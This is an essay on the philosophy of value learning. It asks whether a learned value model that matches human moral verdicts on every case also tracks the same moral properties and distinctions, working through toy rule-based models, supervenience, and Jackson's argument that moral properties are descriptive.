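# The coextension problem: whether value models that match every human verdict preserve the distinctions humans draw

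## What it means for two value models to match on every case

The coextension problem is the question of whether a value model whose verdicts match people's on every case also shares their moral distinctions. A value model is a learned system that takes a described case and returns a moral verdict or score. A verdict is the final judgment alone, such as "wrong" or "permissible", without the reasons for it. Developers can train a value model on cases that people have already judged, then count how often its verdicts match theirs on new ones. Even if every verdict matched, the model might still respond to a different property from the one people respond to, or reach the right answers on grounds that people would reject. Philosophers have worked on parts of this question separately, in metaethics and in the philosophy of language, without calling it the coextension problem.

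"Every case" can mean every case anyone has tried or every possible case. Two models that match on every case tried so far can still disagree on the next one, though some pairs would match on every possible case.

### Terms that apply to the same things

The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to. W. V. Quine gave the standard example of two terms that share an extension in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He wrote that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning. Sorting all animals by whether they have a heart would produce the same two groups as sorting them by whether they have kidneys. This agreement rests on what Quine called "accidental matters of fact", since the idea of an organ that pumps blood does not imply one that filters it.

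The intension of a term is a function: for each possible situation, it gives the term's extension in that situation. Hearts and kidneys come apart at this level. It takes no great imagination to describe a creature with a heart and some quite different organ for cleaning its blood, and in a situation that contains such creatures the two terms apply to different things. (Quine used "intension" as another word for meaning. The function is a coarser thing than a meaning, and two terms can apparently share the function without sharing a meaning, as "triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" do.)

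Terms with the same intension are necessarily coextensive, meaning they apply to the same things in every possible situation. Philosophers call any remaining difference between them hyperintensional. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), a 40% chance of getting a job is necessarily the same prospect as a 60% chance of failing to get it, yet people who hear it put the first way are more inclined to expect success. So human thought is sensitive to differences finer than intension. Whether such differences also exist in the world, and not only in how people think about it, is a harder question.

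A property is a way things can be, and a concept is a way of thinking of a property. Two concepts can pick out the same property, much as "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" name the same planet. Astronomers had to observe the sky to discover this, because they could not have learned it by reflecting on the names. Similarly, a value model could respond to the property that people call wrongness while representing it in a way that no person does. Whether a model responds to the same property as people and whether it uses the same concept are therefore separate questions.

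### Supervenience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* opens with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it matched the first in how much he took, how he took it, the trust his customers had in him, what he did with the money, and all the consequences. The general claim behind this case is moral supervenience, which holds that there can be no moral difference without a descriptive difference. A descriptive property is one that a speaker can ascribe in wholly non-moral terms, such as being round or costing the client her savings.

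Philosophers have had trouble saying exactly what moral properties supervene on, that is, what must differ whenever two things differ morally. If they choose natural properties, they face counterexamples in which two possible worlds are the same in nature but differ morally because of what supernatural beings do to one another. If they choose all properties, the supervenience claim becomes trivial, because moral properties are included. They can avoid this by choosing the properties that descriptive words can express, but a human language may lack words for some difference that matters morally.

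This last worry is a practical one for value models, since a value model receives only a description of each case. It gives two cases with the same description the same verdict, leaving aside any randomness in the output. If people judge the two cases differently because of something the description left out, no model that works from those descriptions can match both verdicts, however good its training.

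Supervenience can be weak or strong. The weak form only compares acts within a single possible world, so rightness could go with maximising happiness in one world and with obeying Kant's categorical imperative in another, as a brute fact. The strong form ties rightness to the same descriptive properties in all worlds. Anyone who speaks of "the correct verdict" on a merely possible case, given its description, assumes the strong form. Under the weak form, the correct verdict on the same description could differ between worlds, and a model that learned the pattern in this world would have learned nothing about the others.

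Neither form explains why the covariation holds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ethics stresses, a supervenience claim in current usage only describes the pattern, and explaining it is a further task.

### Three models, eight cases

In a small example, every case has three features, harm (h), consent (k) and a broken promise (p), each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three models judge these cases.

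- Model A returns "wrong" if (h and not k) or p.
- Model B returns "wrong" if h − k + 2p is at least 1.
- Model C returns "wrong" unless both (no h, or k) and no p.

These rules are simple enough to write on a card, whereas a real value model would have to learn its rule from data. They also aren't very good moral theories. For instance, all three models return "wrong" for breaking a promise harmlessly and with consent, but many people think that the person you made a promise to can release you from it. The example is only meant to show what it means for the models to match.

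| h | k | p | Model A | h − k + 2p | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | permissible | 0 | permissible | permissible |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | wrong | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | permissible | −1 | permissible | permissible |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | permissible | 0 | permissible | permissible |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | 2 | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | 3 | wrong | wrong |
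| 0 | 1 | 1 | wrong | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | wrong | 2 | wrong | wrong |

All three are extensionally equivalent over these eight cases, meaning that they give the same verdict on each one. The term "extensionally equivalent" always needs a stated range, as the next case shows.

If two people consent to a harmless broken promise, then h = 0, k = 2 and p = 1. Model B computes 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, which is below the threshold of 1, and returns "permissible". Model A still returns "wrong", because under its rule a broken promise is enough for that verdict however many people consent. Model B always subtracted one point per consenter, but the cases in the table had at most one consenter, which was too few to change its verdict on a broken promise.

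If harm stays yes/no and only consent becomes a number, A and B disagree exactly when someone breaks a promise and at least two people consent to a harmless breach, or at least three to a harmful one. If harm also becomes a number, the models can disagree in another way, which makes A look worse. When two people suffer harm, one of them consents, and there is no promise, B computes 2 − 1 = 1 and returns "wrong", while A records that there was consent and returns "permissible". So a disagreement between two models that used to match does not by itself show which had the better rule.

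We can also remove the disagreement easily by recording less detail about each case. If consent is recorded as 1 whenever at least one person consents, and harm as 1 whenever anyone suffers it, and both models receive those values, then B never receives a 2 and always agrees with A. So whether A and B match on all possible cases depends partly on what the description of a case can contain.

### Four grades of match

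The easiest match to get is on the training sample, but a model can match every verdict there and still miss an entire moral consideration. With three yes/no features there are eight cases, and so 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign verdicts to them. Suppose the sample contains only the four cases in which everyone keeps their promises. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign verdicts to the other four. One rule that fits the sample perfectly is "wrong if h and not k". It ignores promises, and it disagrees with Model A on three of the four cases outside the sample.

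A match on all actual cases is much more demanding, since it covers every case that has ever come up or ever will. It is still the kind of match that holds between having a heart and having kidneys. Suppose no act ever happens to affect more than one person. Harm and consent then never rise above 1, and Models A and B agree on every actual case, though their rules differ as much as before. They agree only because of which cases happen to occur, and a single harmless broken promise with two people consenting to it would have ended the agreement.

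The difference between matching on all actual cases and matching on all possible ones matters more for a value model than for a zoologist sorting animals. People use moral judgment to choose between acts, most of which they then do not perform, so many of the cases they need judged never become actual. Quine thought that for most purposes extensional agreement is "the nearest approximation to synonymy we need care about". That may be right about dictionaries, but a system that helps somebody decide what to do also has to judge the rejected options correctly.

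Models A and C match on all possible cases, which rules out accidents of that sort. Model C returns "permissible" exactly when (not h, or k) and not p, so it returns "wrong" exactly when at least one of those two parts fails. The part "not h, or k" fails exactly when h and not k, and the part "not p" fails exactly when p. Model C therefore returns "wrong" exactly when (h and not k) or p, which is Model A's rule. This proof uses no fact about harm, consent or promises, so it would hold whatever the three letters stood for. The two rules are logically equivalent, and the models will always return the same verdict provided that both read the features in the same way.

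Most pairs of models cannot be shown to match just by examining their rules, as A and C can, and for them it matters what "possible" means. Philosophers distinguish between what the laws of nature allow, what the meanings of words allow, and what the natures of things allow. Most of them think that gold necessarily has 79 protons in each atom, but people had to discover this empirically. In the same way, two models could match on all possible cases even though no one could show it from their rules alone.

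The last grade is a match in the grounds given. A ground is a feature that makes an act right or wrong, not one that merely accompanies rightness or wrongness. This grade is not simply the next level above the others, because two models can fail it while agreeing on every verdict in the table. Model B scores a harmless act with no broken promise at 0 if nobody consents and −1 if somebody does, so consent counts in the act's favour even though there was no harm to consent to. In Model A, consent only cancels the objection from harm, so it has no effect where there is no harm. Anyone who could see B's scores could learn how it treats consent from the eight original cases, without thinking of a case with two consenters, but they could not learn it from the verdicts in those cases alone.

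Conversely, two judges may cite the same features, such as harm and broken promises, and still reach different verdicts because they weigh them differently. Two models fully match in grounds only if the same features count toward their verdicts in the same way.

### The human verdict

The comparison so far has been between models, but in practice a model is compared with people. People disagree, so "the human verdict" on a case is an idealisation. Taking a majority vote does not fully remove this difficulty. Suppose one judge condemns every broken promise, a second condemns all harm without consent, a third condemns all harm, with or without consent, and none of them condemns anything else. On the eight cases, their majority condemns an act if there is harm and either no consent or a broken promise. None of the three judges holds that view, so a model that matched the majority on every case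 would disagree with each judge on at least one.

Merely possible cases depend more on the idealisation, because nobody has given a verdict on most of them and there is only the verdict that somebody would give. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* is unusually explicit about the assumption this requires. Shah considers whether an AI system could learn from human behaviour a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that captures what people care about. To set practical limits aside, he supposes that researchers can put a person into any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do.

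One reader objected that a person with different life experiences is a different person with different values, so the results would not form a single function. Shah suggested starting from the present person and keeping their real memories. But he granted that if different experiences do produce different values, the framework of finding the true human utility function is doomed. He also broadly agreed that someone who hears one convincing moral argument but misses another may end up with different goals in life.

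Verdicts on described cases have the same problem as utility functions inferred from behaviour, because a person's verdict on a strange case depends on how they came to the case and what they had heard beforehand. A claim that a model matches the human verdict on all possible cases therefore presupposes a choice of judge and of the conditions for judging. Making that choice does not settle whether the model shares the judge's distinctions, but that question is easiest to see once disagreement over verdicts is set aside.

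### What could separate A from C?

Model B gave itself away on a new case. Model C never will. What, if anything, could still separate A from C?

It is natural to read C as A in a different notation, especially since the two rules have matching parts. C's two conditions fail exactly where A's two clauses hold, so if we can explain a verdict under A by a broken promise, we can explain it under C by the failure of the condition about promises. This is harder to say of other rules that are just as equivalent to A. A bare list of the five wrong rows in the table agrees with A on every case that those yes/no features can describe, but nothing in the list shows that the four rows with a broken promise belong together. If logical equivalence were enough to make two rules the same in every respect that matters, the list would also be A in a different notation.

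The order of explanation offers another argument that even Models A and C differ. Some philosophers hold that a double negation is true because the plain statement is true, and never the reverse, although each follows from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hyperintensionality includes this among its examples of grounding. Model C in effect finds an act wrong when it is not the case that the act is free of every objection. If explanation does run in only one direction, the condition in Model A's rule is what makes the act wrong, and the condition in Model C's rule follows from it. That is a big assumption, and the argument concerns how the two rules relate to wrongness. It doesn't settle what it would mean for a system to use one rule rather than the other when its verdicts fit both.

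Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, worked through a problem of the same shape about grammar. He imagined two systems of English grammar, an old-fashioned one that leans on Latin and a streamlined one due to Jespersen, which determine the same infinite set of well-formed sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first system and boys at another school by the second, and in the end they all sound alike. Both systems fit the behaviour of all the boys, since both describe it truly. Each system guides only half of them, because guiding is a matter of cause and effect, and for Quine a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. (He admitted that the two real grammars fall short of equivalence at some points. Real pairs of value models probably do too.)

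If a programmer typed in A's rule, we know that this rule guides the system. A trained network is more like a native speaker, who never learned English from either book. Noam Chomsky and his followers, as Quine read them, held that such a speaker unconsciously follows one of the equivalent systems and that the linguist's job is to find out which. Quine challenged this view by asking what would count as evidence for it, though he did not call it nonsense. The evidence would have to be some detectable disposition other than the speaker's judgments of which sentences are well formed, because the two systems agree on all of those judgments. One example would be a readiness to make or accept certain transformations or inferences and not others.

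Quine also warned against trying to settle the matter by asking the speakers. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. A linguist who asks the speakers which division is real is asking a question that nobody yet understands, because the linguist still needs a test of what "real" means here. Asking a value model whether it uses rule A or rule C has the same defect. Its answer is one more output, and until someone has said what would make that answer true, it cannot decide between two rules that fit all the other outputs. Quine allowed that an inquiry might one day convince him that one system is in the native mind in a way that its equivalent is not, but he said this would depend in part on getting the criteria clear.

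## Jackson's argument that moral properties are descriptive properties

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson argued from coextension that moral properties are descriptive properties. He claimed that for every moral term there is a purely descriptive term, perhaps an enormously long one, that applies to the same things in every possible situation. If a value model matched people's verdicts on all possible cases, its rule would in effect be such a term, because the model works from descriptions. If Jackson is right, and people's verdicts are correct, the model would be responding to wrongness itself, even if no one would call its rule a moral principle.

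Jackson assumes that moral sentences state facts, and so are true or false. He then has to explain how those facts fit into a world that we can apparently describe without moral words, a problem he calls the location problem. Commands raise no such problem, because nothing makes a command true. Brandom (2006) notes in *Jackson—Week 6* that Simon Blackburn treats the problem as a reason to give up the assumption that moral sentences state facts.

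### From supervenience to coextension

The argument goes as follows.

1. If two possible worlds are exactly alike descriptively, they are exactly alike ethically.
2. Every world where a moral sentence E is true has a descriptive nature, and some sentence in purely descriptive terms gives that nature in full.
3. Joining purely descriptive sentences with "or" makes another purely descriptive sentence.
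4. So for every moral sentence E there is a purely descriptive sentence D such that E entails D and D entails E.
5. By the same construction, for every moral predicate there is a purely descriptive predicate that is necessarily coextensive with it.
6. Necessarily coextensive predicates ascribe the same property.
7. So moral properties are descriptive properties.

Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van Roojen*, define descriptive terms as those that remain once ethical and evaluative terms are removed. They prefer "descriptive" to "natural" or "physical" because the description has to include everything that could make a moral difference. If there were immaterial souls, their agony would matter morally, so the description would have to include it. They also distinguish ascribing a property from merely denoting it. The phrase "the property Moore most discusses in his first book" denotes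 goodness without using a moral word, but unlike "is good", it does not ascribe goodness to anything.

E stands for any sentence about ethical nature. "Someone acted wrongly" is one example, because it can be true only in a world that has some ethical nature, and its truth value can change only if that nature changes. The definition excludes "Someone acted wrongly or grass is green", which would be true in a world of green grass with nobody in it.

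Let w₁, w₂ and so on be all the worlds where E is true. Let D₁ be the full descriptive account of w₁, D₂ that of w₂, and so on. D is the sentence "D₁ or D₂ or …", with one description for each of these worlds.

E entails D almost by construction. If E is true in a world, that world is on the list, so one of the descriptions joined in D is true there, which makes D true.

The entailment from D to E depends on supervenience. Suppose D is true in some world v. Then one of the descriptions, say D₃, is true in v, so v is descriptively exactly like w₃. By supervenience, v is also ethically exactly like w₃. E is true in w₃, and its truth value cannot differ between worlds that are ethically exactly alike, so E is true in v as well.

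The eight cases of harm, consent and broken promises show the argument on a small scale, with cases in place of worlds. If we write each row as three digits, in that order, then "wrong" becomes "100 or 001 or 101 or 011 or 111". Every wrong case is on this list because we put it there, but every act that fits a description on the list must also be wrong. If two acts both had the description 110, with harm and consent but no broken promise, and only one of them was wrong, then no list could work, because leaving 110 off would miss the wrong act and including it would count the permissible one as wrong.

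Jackson's construction takes the wrong cases as given and lists their descriptions. Nobody could use it to find out which acts are wrong, so D is not a moral theory. The construction shows that a descriptive equivalent of "wrong" exists, but not whether anyone could find a shorter one, like Model A's rule.

In *Non-Naturalism*, Suikkanen gives a version of the argument about predicates that goes act by act. Each possible right act has a complete description (D₁, D₂, and so on), which includes its relations to everything else in its world. The predicate "is D₁ or D₂ or …" then applies to all possible right acts and to no others.

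This result is stronger than what many physicalists claim about the mind. They hold that everything in our world is physical, but admit that there could be a world physically just like ours with a ghost added, so physical language cannot mark every possible mental difference. Jackson thinks that ethics allows no similar exception, because a descriptive account of that world would already include the ghost. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, quotes him as saying that ethical ways of partitioning the possibilities "make no distinctions that are not mirrored in descriptive ways of partitioning them", and suspects an equivocation on "distinction". If drawing a distinction just means sorting possible cases into groups, then "100 or 001 or 101 or 011 or 111" draws exactly the same distinction as Model A's rule. But people also distinguish harming someone from breaking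 a promise to them, and the list doesn't mark that difference among the cases it groups together.

The step from coextension to identity of property is the most disputed part of the argument. Jackson and Pettit take properties to be ways things might be, and say that the derivation is "not a proof" that ethical properties are descriptive but establishes a very strong case. Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, quotes Jackson as later calling necessary coextension a "strong but not apodictic" (short of certain) reason for identity.

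### Moral functionalism

So far the argument implies only that rightness is some descriptive property. To say which one, Jackson uses moral functionalism, a theory he developed with Philip Pettit. On this theory, moral terms get their meanings from their places in folk morality, the network of moral opinions and habits of reasoning that ordinary people share.

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, divide folk morality into three kinds of clause. Input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, such as that killing is typically wrong. Internal role clauses connect moral matters with each other, such as that what is best is always permissible. Output clauses connect moral belief with conduct: people who come to believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. (Jackson and Pettit expect philosophers to quarrel with almost any example, but they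 think that such quarrels are about the details of the network and not about whether there is one.)

A technique for defining the terms of a scientific theory, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, lets us define moral terms by a theory that uses them without circularity. A tiny folk morality might have three clauses: torturing people for fun is wrong, anyone who knowingly does something wrong is blameworthy, and people who believe that an act is wrong tend to avoid it. If we replace "wrong" with x₁ and "blameworthy" with x₂ throughout, we get a claim with no moral words in it: there are properties x₁ and x₂ such that torturing people for fun has x₁, anyone who knowingly does something with x₁ has x₂, and people who believe that an act has x₁ tend to avoid it. To be wrong is to have the property that takes the place of x₁.

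In the general form, T is the whole of folk morality with variables in place of its n moral terms, and xᵢ is the variable that replaced "right":

y is right if and only if (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

Here ∃ means "there is". Since no moral word appears inside the brackets, Jackson and Pettit think this definition also explains supervenience, whereas a bare statement of the pattern does not. The moral facts follow from the non-moral ones because of what the moral words mean.

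Jackson takes the relevant network to be mature folk morality, which is what folk morality would become after debate and critical reflection. He does not use current folk morality because it may contain inconsistencies and attitudes that people would do better to drop.

He also has to answer G. E. Moore's open question argument. Suppose, to borrow an illustration of Jackson's, that rightness turned out to be maximising expected hedonic value, roughly the expected balance of pleasure over pain. A follower of Moore would reply that we can sensibly ask whether an act that maximises pleasure is right, but not whether a right act is right, so the two cannot mean the same. Jackson compares this doubt with doubt about a long addition. Hatzimoysis (2002), in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*, supplies an example:

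145 = 9 + 38 + 11 + 35 + 1 + 12 + 8 + 6 + 3 + 5 + 17

A competent adult can doubt a claim even if it could not have been false and can be checked without an experiment. Jackson thinks we can doubt a correct analysis of rightness in the same way, because the route from the descriptive to the ethical is long and we may have made a mistake.

Hatzimoysis thinks the analogy fails. Everyone agrees that both sides of the equation denote numbers, but philosophers dispute whether "right" denotes anything in the way that descriptive words do, and if so, whether it denotes the same sort of thing. He is correct that the sum gives no reason to believe that the ethical is descriptive. But Jackson may only need it to show that we can sensibly doubt a true identity that reflection alone could establish. The sum is good enough for that, and his positive case rests on supervenience.

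The appeal to maturity is harder to defend. In *Red, Bitter, Best*, a critical notice of Jackson's book, Yablo points out that morality might develop in a direction we would regard as misguided, if tomorrow's moralists relied on tendentious analogies or gave in to self-interest. Present-day morality doesn't commit us to accepting whatever people end up believing. So "mature" has to mean something like "developed reasonably", and "reasonable" is an evaluative word. If Jackson defines "reasonable" in the same way, as whatever fills the reasonableness role in people's mature theory of reasons, he must already know what counts as reasonable development to say which theory is the mature one.

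### Worlds, acts and too many candidates

Williamson (2001) objected separately to Jackson's derivation of coextension and to moral functionalism in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*. He argued that the derivation requires a stronger supervenience claim than the one Jackson cites, and that such stronger claims are more dubious.

Jackson's premise compares whole worlds, while a predicate like "is wrong" sorts individual acts. Suppose a world is made of two exactly similar halves. In each half, one person does the same thing to another, and any description that fits one act also fits the other, even if it mentions the other half. Suppose also that one act is wrong and the other is permissible. This is compatible with Jackson's premise, as long as every world with the same description also contains one wrong act and one permissible act. The sentence "someone acted wrongly" would still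 have a descriptive equivalent, but the predicate "is wrong" would not.

This supposition is bizarre. Most people would say that if the acts are the same in every descriptive respect, they are both wrong or both permissible. That is weak supervenience, which compares acts within a single world. Coextension does follow if we add weak supervenience to Jackson's premise. Take two acts in different worlds that have the same complete description, including their relations to everything else. Their worlds must then be descriptively alike and so, by Jackson's premise, ethically alike. We can therefore pair off the acts in the two worlds so that partners match in both description and moral status. The first act's partner is in the same world as the second act and has the same description. By weak supervenience those two share a moral status, so the original two acts do too.

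So Williamson's objection seems to be correct about the argument as Jackson stated it, but easy to repair, since the judgment about the embezzling bank manager was already about acts. Suikkanen builds the stronger claim into his version, and argues that Jackson's argument fails for other reasons even if we grant that claim. The repair won't satisfy anyone who doubts supervenience itself, as Hattiangadi does in *Moral supervenience* (2020) on the basis of what we can conceive.

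Williamson also objects that Jackson's definitions assume that exactly one set of properties satisfies folk morality. A folk morality with few and vague clauses is easy to satisfy, but for the same reason more than one set of properties may satisfy it. In the three-clause example, either causing severe pain or using people for amusement against their will could take the place of x₁. These are different properties, because setting a broken leg without an anaesthetic causes severe pain but doesn't use the patient for amusement.

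If two sets of properties fit, the formula for "right" gives strange results. It only requires that some set fit, so an act counts as right when it has the "right" member of either. An act that has the "right" member of one set and the "wrong" member of the other would be both right and wrong. We could require that only one set fit, but then "right" would name nothing if two did. Adding more clauses would leave fewer sets that fit, and with enough clauses there may be none.

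Supervenience doesn't help here. As Yablo observes about "reasonable", it shows at most that any decent candidate for the role is descriptive, and there could be many such candidates, none of which deserves to be called *the* property.

In their 2023 chapter, Jackson and Pettit consider a related problem, in which reflection leads people to several consistent theories instead of one. They hope that people will converge. If people don't, Jackson and Pettit are willing to say that moral words differ somewhat in meaning from one theory to another, so that some apparent moral disagreements are merely verbal, and they allow that there may be "a degree of indeterminacy". They could say the same if several sets of properties satisfied a single theory. A value model would then have no uniquely correct verdict to match in some cases, even if the judges were ideal.

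### Is an infinite "or" a predicate at all?

There are presumably infinitely many possible worlds, so D may be infinitely long. Brandom adds that numbering the worlds w₁, w₂ and so on assumes that we can count them off one by one. But if particles can occupy any point along a line, there are more possible arrangements of them, and so more worlds, than there are whole numbers. Brandom asks what a language with disjunctions of that size would look like and how words such as "all" and "some" would work in it.

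Describing each world in full is already a problem, before the descriptions are joined with "or". Any language with a finite alphabet and sentences of finite length has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers. If there are more worlds than that, most of them have no sentence of their own that describes them in full. So Jackson needs an infinitary language, which allows infinitely long expressions, and Brandom notes that he is willing to use one. Jackson also accepts that people may need ethical language in practice, but he denies that it picks out a feature of the world that an ideal descriptive language would miss.

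Majors grants the infinitely long predicate for the sake of argument but questions whether it refers to a property. On some theories of properties it trivially does, because joining any properties with "or" yields another property. On stricter theories there may be no infinitely disjunctive properties, and Suikkanen lists this among critics' objections. If this objection is correct, the predicate is still coextensive with "right", but there is no descriptive property for rightness to be identical with.

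It is also unclear which words are descriptive. Jackson treats "honest" as a borderline case and offers to leave out anything that seems suspect. But the more words we leave out, the less plausible supervenience becomes. Brandom's extreme example is a vocabulary that can only distinguish things with a mass of at least one gram from everything else, and two acts could match in that respect and differ morally. If we count too many words as descriptive, the conclusion follows too easily. Someone might count "she believes that killing is wrong, and her belief is true" as a description of a person and her belief, though it implies that killing is wrong. People who write cases for a value model face a similar choice, since a description that contains the word "cruel" already states much of the verdict.

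### Brown's version without the detour

Brown (2011), in *A New and Improved Supervenience Argument for Ethical Descriptivism*, found it curious that Jackson's argument starts and finishes with metaphysics but takes a "linguistic detour" in between. Brown's own version is about properties throughout:

1. Ethical properties supervene on descriptive properties.
2. If they do, then any ethical property that is not descriptive is redundant.
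3. No properties are redundant.
4. So all ethical properties are descriptive properties.

A property is redundant, in Brown's sense, if we could distinguish all the same possibilities without it. If we deleted the verdicts from the table of eight cases, every row would still differ from every other in harm, consent or promises. The same is true of whole worlds if supervenience holds, because any two worlds that differ ethically also differ descriptively. A non-descriptive property of wrongness would therefore be redundant.

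This version needs no infinite sentence. It also avoids the problem of the world with two similar halves, because Brown concludes only that there are no non-descriptive ethical properties and never claims that a descriptive predicate is coextensive with "wrong". He allows that a predicate can apply to things without corresponding to a property.

Brown justifies the ban on redundant properties by parsimony, the principle that we should not posit more than we need. Wielenberg (2011), in *The Failure of Brown’s New Supervenience Argument*, replied that people can have good reasons to believe in a property other than its use in telling possibilities apart. For example, some philosophers think conscious experience is distinct from anything physical even though brain states necessitate it. Their view may be false, but the redundancy of the extra properties is not enough reason to reject it. Some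 moral realists likewise think they can simply see that certain events are good or bad, so that moral properties are part of what a theory has to explain.

Brown (2012), in *Still No Redundant Properties*, replied that such reasons may exist but be outweighed. We can explain why events seem to people to have non-natural moral properties without positing those properties, much as we can explain why some people feel the presence of dead relatives without positing ghosts. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument less decisive than its numbered steps make it look. A reader who finds the appearance of irreducible moral properties compelling can accept supervenience, give parsimony some weight, and still reasonably think that the appearance outweighs it.

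### A value model that matches everywhere

Suppose that a value model, given complete descriptions, returns "wrong" for all and only the wrong acts in every possible case. Its rule is then necessarily coextensive with "is wrong", and if Jackson's identity step holds, the model tracks the same property that people track when they judge correctly. Once we repair the argument as above, supervenience guarantees that such a rule exists, but not that a finite system could store it or that training would find it.

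Stratton-Lake argues that even if "is right" and Jackson's long predicate ascribe one property, we have learned only that they are two labels for the same thing. Similarly, someone who learns that the Morning Star is the Evening Star has not learned what sort of planet it is. This is a serious objection to Jackson's conclusion about the nature of rightness, but it does not affect the claim about the model, which would track the property whether or not it is descriptive.

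On Jackson's account, "wrong" names the property that fills its role in mature folk morality. People's verdicts today include mistakes, so a model that matched all of them would track a different property from wrongness. To track wrongness, it would have to match the verdicts people would give after the right kind of reflection, and Yablo's circle makes it hard to specify that kind of reflection without using evaluative words.

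Even a model that tracked the right property need not have the concept of wrongness. Someone can write down 145 without knowing that it is the total of the eleven numbers above, and a model could apply Jackson's D to every case without anything in it that corresponds to thinking of an act as wrong. Moral functionalism gives a reason to expect this gap, because according to Jackson and Pettit, people learn what moral terms mean by mastering the input, internal role and output clauses together. A value model that takes in cases and returns "wrong" or "permissible" has at best learned the input clauses. It may be unable to infer that someone who acted wrongly owes an apology, and returning "wrong" for an act need not make it less likely to recommend that act.

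## Whether necessarily coextensive predicates name the same property

Jackson's argument gets from predicates that match everywhere to a single property by a general principle:

*Two predicates ascribe the same property if and only if they are necessarily coextensive.*

If two predicates ascribe the same property, they must apply to the same things in every possible situation. Otherwise, something could both have the property and lack it. This much is uncontroversial, but the converse, that predicates which apply to the same things in every possible situation ascribe the same property, is disputed. Bart Streumer defends it in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), where he uses it to reach a much bleaker conclusion than Jackson's.

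"Possible" here means metaphysically possible, or allowed by the natures of things. Moberger (2019), in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, explains why the principle needs this sense rather than a weaker or stronger one. Properties that occur together only because of the laws of nature could occur separately under other laws, so they can't be identical. Jackson's opponents are non-naturalists, who hold that moral properties are distinct from natural ones. If the principle required a match that follows from the meanings of words, it would not threaten them, because they don't think anyone could derive the match from meanings alone.

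### Why anyone would accept the principle

Jackson and Streumer think of a property as a way objects can be. The predicate "is red" divides possible objects into those that are red and those that are not. If another predicate divides them into the same two groups, it is hard to say what other property it could ascribe.

Another argument that necessarily coextensive predicates ascribe the same property appeals to economy. Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, notes that this principle is simple to state and, other things being equal, leaves us with fewer properties. Every red thing is also red and self-identical, red and either round or not round, and red and such that 7 is prime. If each of these predicates ascribed its own property, a tomato would have infinitely many properties because of its colour alone. As Suikkanen points out, non-naturalists can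 avoid this by claiming that only some necessarily coextensive predicates ascribe different properties. But then they need to say which ones, and Streumer asks them for a reason better than intuition.

One theory of properties makes the principle true by definition, because it takes a property to be an intension, a function from possible worlds to sets of things. Let R(w) be the set of right acts in world w, and D(w) the set of acts in w that fit Jackson's long list of descriptions. If the predicates are necessarily coextensive, R(w) = D(w) for every w. Functions with the same value for every input are the same function, so R = D.

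Suikkanen knows of no better argument for the principle, but he thinks the theory has serious drawbacks. It counts any function from worlds to sets of objects as a property, so a few objects picked at random from each world would all share a property. The theory also requires translating "courage is a virtue" into a claim about courageous people or about the word "courageous", which philosophers have found hard to do.

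McNaughton and Rawling, in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, concede that Jackson's conclusion is hard to deny if properties are sets of their possible instances, so they attack that conception. They also quote David Lewis, who often used that conception himself. Lewis asked whether we want to count being three-angled and being three-sided as different properties, and answered, "Sometimes we do, sometimes we don't." If he is right, "property" has a coarse use and a fine use, and part of the dispute is about which one suits ethics. Streumer seems to allow something similar, since he told Stratton-Lake in correspondence that he does not deny that there are also properties in a minimal sense, in which each predicate has its own property.

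### Sides and angles

In Euclidean geometry, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, because two sides of a triangle are equal exactly when the angles opposite them are equal. "Triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" are therefore necessarily coextensive, so they name the same property if all necessarily coextensive predicates do.

Jackson accepts this result and says the difference lies in how we conceive the world, not in the world itself. Majors thinks this comes close to begging the question. One predicate concerns the lengths of sides and the other the sizes of angles, and sides are not angles.

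Jackson can agree that sides are not angles. Even by his principle, "has equal sides" and "has equal angles" ascribe different properties, because a rhombus can have equal sides and unequal angles. The dispute is about whether there are still two properties once we add "is a triangle" to both. If properties combine as numbers do, there may be only one, just as 3 + 1 and 2 + 2 are the same number. If they combine as words do, there are two, because different words make different phrases.

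Marshall sees no reason to assume that facts are structured like sentences rather than like pictures. His example is a wire bent into a triangle. The sentence "the wire is a closed straight-sided figure with three angles" contains a word for angles, which the matching sentence about sides lacks. But anyone who draws a closed, straight-sided figure with three angles has also drawn one with three sides.

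The sentence-like view also leads to a paradox, which Marshall mentions as a consideration against it. Suppose that "everything is F" and "everything is G" state the same thing only if F and G are the same property. Let [F] be what "everything is F" states, and let Z be the property of being [F] for some property F that [F] lacks. Then [Z] has Z if and only if it lacks Z.

- If it does, then [Z] is [F] for some F that [Z] lacks. By our supposition F must be Z, so [Z] lacks Z.
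- If it doesn't, then [Z] is [F] for a property it lacks, namely Z, so it has Z.

Either answer leads to a contradiction. The argument supposes that "everything is F" and "everything is G" state different things whenever F and G are different properties. This supposition fails under the coarse principle, on which necessarily coextensive predicates name the same property, because the two sentences can then state the same thing even when F and G differ, for instance when neither sentence could possibly be true. Philosophers who favour structured properties have proposed ways out, including one in 2022. It is also possible to reject the coarse principle without holding that properties copy sentences in every detail, so the paradox is a problem only for opponents who do hold this.

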